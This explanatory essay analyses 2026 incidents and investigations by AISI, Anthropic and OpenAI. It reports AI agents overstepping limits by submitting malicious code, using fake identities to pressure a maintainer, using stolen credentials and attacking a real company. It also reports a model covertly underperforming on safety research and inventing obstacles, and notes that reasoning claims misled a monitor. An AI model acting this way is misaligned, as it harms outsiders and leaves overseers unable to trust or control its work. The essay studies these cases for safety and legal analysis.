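In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity exercises. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

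Investigators of such an incident can read the model's written reasoning, return the model to the moment before it acted, change one fact and see what it does, which no court can do with a human defendant. In August, AISI still wasn't sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

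### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so perhaps it attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated results so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the target.

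With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. The true rate could be as low as 89% (a one-sided 95% bound), so the edits reduced it little, if at all. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

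This shows that Mythos 5 had the information and could draw the right conclusion from it. It is weaker evidence that the model drew that conclusion during the attack. Asking a model about harm prompts it to consider harm, and nobody had asked in the runs where it attacked. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model. Similarly, a driver who was speeding without thinking about the limit might still state it correctly when asked.

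The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the models were asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Another possible explanation for the 25 attacks is that Mythos 5 was following its own notes. The edited summary still listed the attack among its planned next steps. Removing that plan while keeping the 16 edits would test this.

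### Motivated reasoning, or a habit of assuming a simulation?

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers who use these assistants have such files too. Mythos 5 also argued that the maintainer couldn't be an outsider because a genuine exercise would never let it attack one, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

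Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

A more mundane explanation is that developers train agents largely in simulations, so the model learned to expect one and would mistake real surroundings for simulated ones whatever it was trying to achieve. One result counts somewhat against this. The longer Mythos 5 spent on the attack, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated, although an AI grader judged that in 18 of 25 runs the new evidence pointed away from any link to the exercise. But a model that tends to agree with its own earlier text would show the same trend. A better test would be a task that the model could complete only by concluding that its surroundings were real. If it still said they were simulated, it would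 not be choosing its conclusion to help it complete the task.

### Why Anthropic called its models reckless

Mythos 5 had also attacked real systems during Anthropic's own testing. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

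In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed such attacks to the model's belief that the targets were simulated. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, withdrew that explanation. Anthropic now says it should not have relied only on the model's statements to make strong claims about its beliefs.

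Researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real by showing separate copies of it each result from the incident in isolation. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, that conclusion had appeared clearly in the model's reasoning for about 1% of the results.

Some of this difference is reasonable, because a model that has been told it has no internet access should discount a single sign that it does. Suppose the odds in favour of a simulation start at 99 to 1, and each result is twice as likely on the real internet. After seven independent results, the odds in favour of the real internet are:

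(1 / 99) × 2⁷ ≈ 1.3

So seven results would be enough to make the real internet the more likely explanation, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. The results weren't fully independent, since a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them. An internal research model at Anthropic reached roughly that conclusion in another incident. But if every sign of reality is also a sign of a good replica, no evidence can change the model's conclusion.

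Anthropic's researchers then checked whether the model's stated view affected what it did. They replayed the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger signs. Only a blunt statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

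Timing may partly explain why one blunt statement worked here when 16 edits had failed in AISI's replays. When Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits as the last thing the model read, the model stopped 90% of the time. It stopped only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work came after the reminder. AISI put its edits in a long summary, then let the model work for many turns.

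Anthropic defines recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. The replays are good evidence of that propensity. Legal recklessness also requires awareness of the risk, and the best evidence of awareness is in the chain of thought. After noticing signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real library would be an attack and "not okay", then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

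When researchers paused the model at about that point and asked how likely it was that its target was real, it said 5% in one exchange. A person who consciously took a 5% chance of attacking strangers' computers to win a game might well be reckless. But when the researchers asked why it was proceeding, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. We don't know whether either estimate affected its decision to attack.

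Evidence from inside the model didn't settle the matter. A tool that translates activations into English gave signs that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called it simulated. The tool can make things up, and Anthropic treats this result as weak. To interpret the result, we would also need to know how often the tool gives the same signs in a genuine simulation.

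### Mistakes about permission and a lucky stop

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, attacking a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. When asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said in 75% of its answers that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made little difference to the model's behaviour. The model interacted with the company's systems in about 69% of replays. Adding a banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a forceful note to the same effect reduced it to zero.

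This is good evidence that permission mattered to what Opus 4.7 did. Its position was a little like that of Morissette, who knew he was taking the bomb casings but said he thought they were abandoned. Opus 4.7 had much less reason to assume it had permission, and almost never checked. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always conceded that nobody had. This is weaker evidence, because models often give way to a sceptical questioner.

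The internal research model eventually recognised that it was dealing with a real company and stopped. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic had described this in July as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when researchers replayed the moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Replacing the company with a fictional one reduced this rate to zero. Recognising a real company therefore mattered, but the original stop was partly luck.

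Giving the same model an approved way to abandon a broken task had a much larger effect. With that option, it gave up within four turns in every run when its target went offline. This supports the view that these models attacked outsiders to finish the task, rather than because they wanted to harm anyone.

### Was Mythos 5 dishonest?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

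AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, describes one account that posed as another human user and endorsed the malicious code. A false endorsement seems to have no use except to make the reviewer think that someone independent approved. This is much better evidence of an aim to mislead than the buyer agent's invented budget, which might have been just a detail the model filled in.

How we should describe the deception still depends partly on whether Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was real. If it took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, the false endorsement was closer to a bluff in a game than to a lie told to a stranger. The evidence supports calling the tactic dishonest, but it doesn't establish that the model meant to deceive someone it believed was real.

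Anthropic also looked for dishonesty towards the researchers. In the incident involving Mythos 5, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when told that the answer was a private note. The difference might mean that it was holding something back from its operators, but Anthropic says the effect isn't large. The words "private note" could also have prompted the model to write about doubts.

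### Did newer models improve?

AISI and Anthropic both built simulated exercises to see how common such attacks were. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did better than it in both, but the rates were very different:

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

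The figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted more kinds of act and used an automated auditor to try to provoke misconduct. But they do show that the difference between models is more reliable than any single rate.

In AISI's exercise, newer OpenAI models tried more often to deliver malicious code to an outsider. GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet.

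XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why the newer Claude models did better. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that these models more often realised they were taking an alignment test. Anthropic thinks better training helped, and supports this by comparing two models it trained from the same partly trained version of Mythos 5. The one that practised more on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, against 4 for the released Mythos 5, on a scale where 10 is worst. This shows that training can reduce biased reasoning in simulated tests, but not how much of the improvement would remain if a model didn't suspect a test.

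In Anthropic's exercises, every model that did serious harm first wrote, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. But Mythos 5 had written much the same thing while it was on the real internet, so its claim to be in a simulation is little evidence that it is in one. The claim can also mislead monitors. An Anthropic monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

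### Covert underperformance at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when researchers presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when they presented matched tasks as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Staff had also seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

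Because the tasks were matched, the drop in performance is good evidence that the framing affected the work. The drop was associated with ethical doubts, but the doubts may not have caused it. Safety research can involve teaching a model to evade monitors, and a description of such work might prompt the model to write about ethics and also make it perform worse for some other reason. Researchers could test whether the doubts caused the drop by keeping the safety framing and changing only how objectionable the work was, or by removing the doubts from the model's reasoning.

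The gap grew during reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour), but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. "Covert" is a fair description in the sense that the model did worse without saying so, but the evidence only suggests that it decided to hide its objections. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, a judgement that doesn't depend on why the model did worse.

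The investigations differ in how well their evidence supports the words they use:

| Investigation | Main control | Explanations left open | Wording | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Same summary with 0 to 16 edits | Following its earlier plan; expecting simulations | "Motivated reasoning" | Biased, yes; the motive is plausible but untested |
| Anthropic on the AISI incident | Replays in AISI's parallel study | Treating the reviewer as part of a game | "Dishonesty" | Yes for the tactic; not for deceiving someone it believed was real |
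| Anthropic on its own incidents | Replays with signs of reality or lack of permission | Momentum from earlier actions; expecting simulations | "Recklessness" | Yes as Anthropic defines it; awareness of the risk is less certain |
| OpenAI | Matched tasks with different framings | Other effects of the framing | "Covert underperformance" | Yes for unreported poor work; not for deliberate concealment |

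### Who should answer for the attacks?

Many explanations for the intrusions concern people's choices. AISI deliberately turned on internet access and turned off safeguards, and accepted that its design had partly enabled the behaviour. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error had also left the exercise without an apparent solution. Anthropic blamed a "failure of operational security" for its own incidents, according to TechSpot. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure was a lack of monitoring. These criticisms would apply equally if the agents had no beliefs or intentions.

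Anthropic's training decisions are also more relevant to its responsibility than Mythos 5's beliefs. The company had trained a version of the model on early tasks that taught it to accept legitimate obstacles, but released a version trained without those tasks, which employees found much more usable. Tests at the time showed a small decline in alignment, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a negligence case, a court could ask whether a careful developer would have made the same choice with the information Anthropic had.

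Regulators have also focused on companies. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Under that approach, a company couldn't avoid responsibility by arguing that its agent had decided to deceive someone, and the regulator wouldn't need to find out whether the agent had made that decision.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers the tests. If it doesn't, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that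 broke the rules intentionally or negligently. This test concerns the provider's state of mind, not the AI system's.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, and Forkast reports that Lieu called the bill more urgent after AISI's disclosure. The case for being able to stop an agent depends on what the agent might do, whether or not it intends anything.

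In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that the usual arguments don't justify doing so. Without that status, Mythos 5 can't be a defendant, whatever it knew. Gervais and Nay's parity argument gives more weight to the agent's apparent purpose, and they would probably count the fake accounts as strong evidence of that purpose. But they too want people and companies to bear the legal consequences.

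Intent matters most in criminal law. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at AISI wanted Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer, so proof that the model knew its target was real would not establish that a person had the required intent. Anyone who has read those accounts and runs the same exercise with open internet access and no monitoring would find it much harder to claim that they were unaware of the risk.
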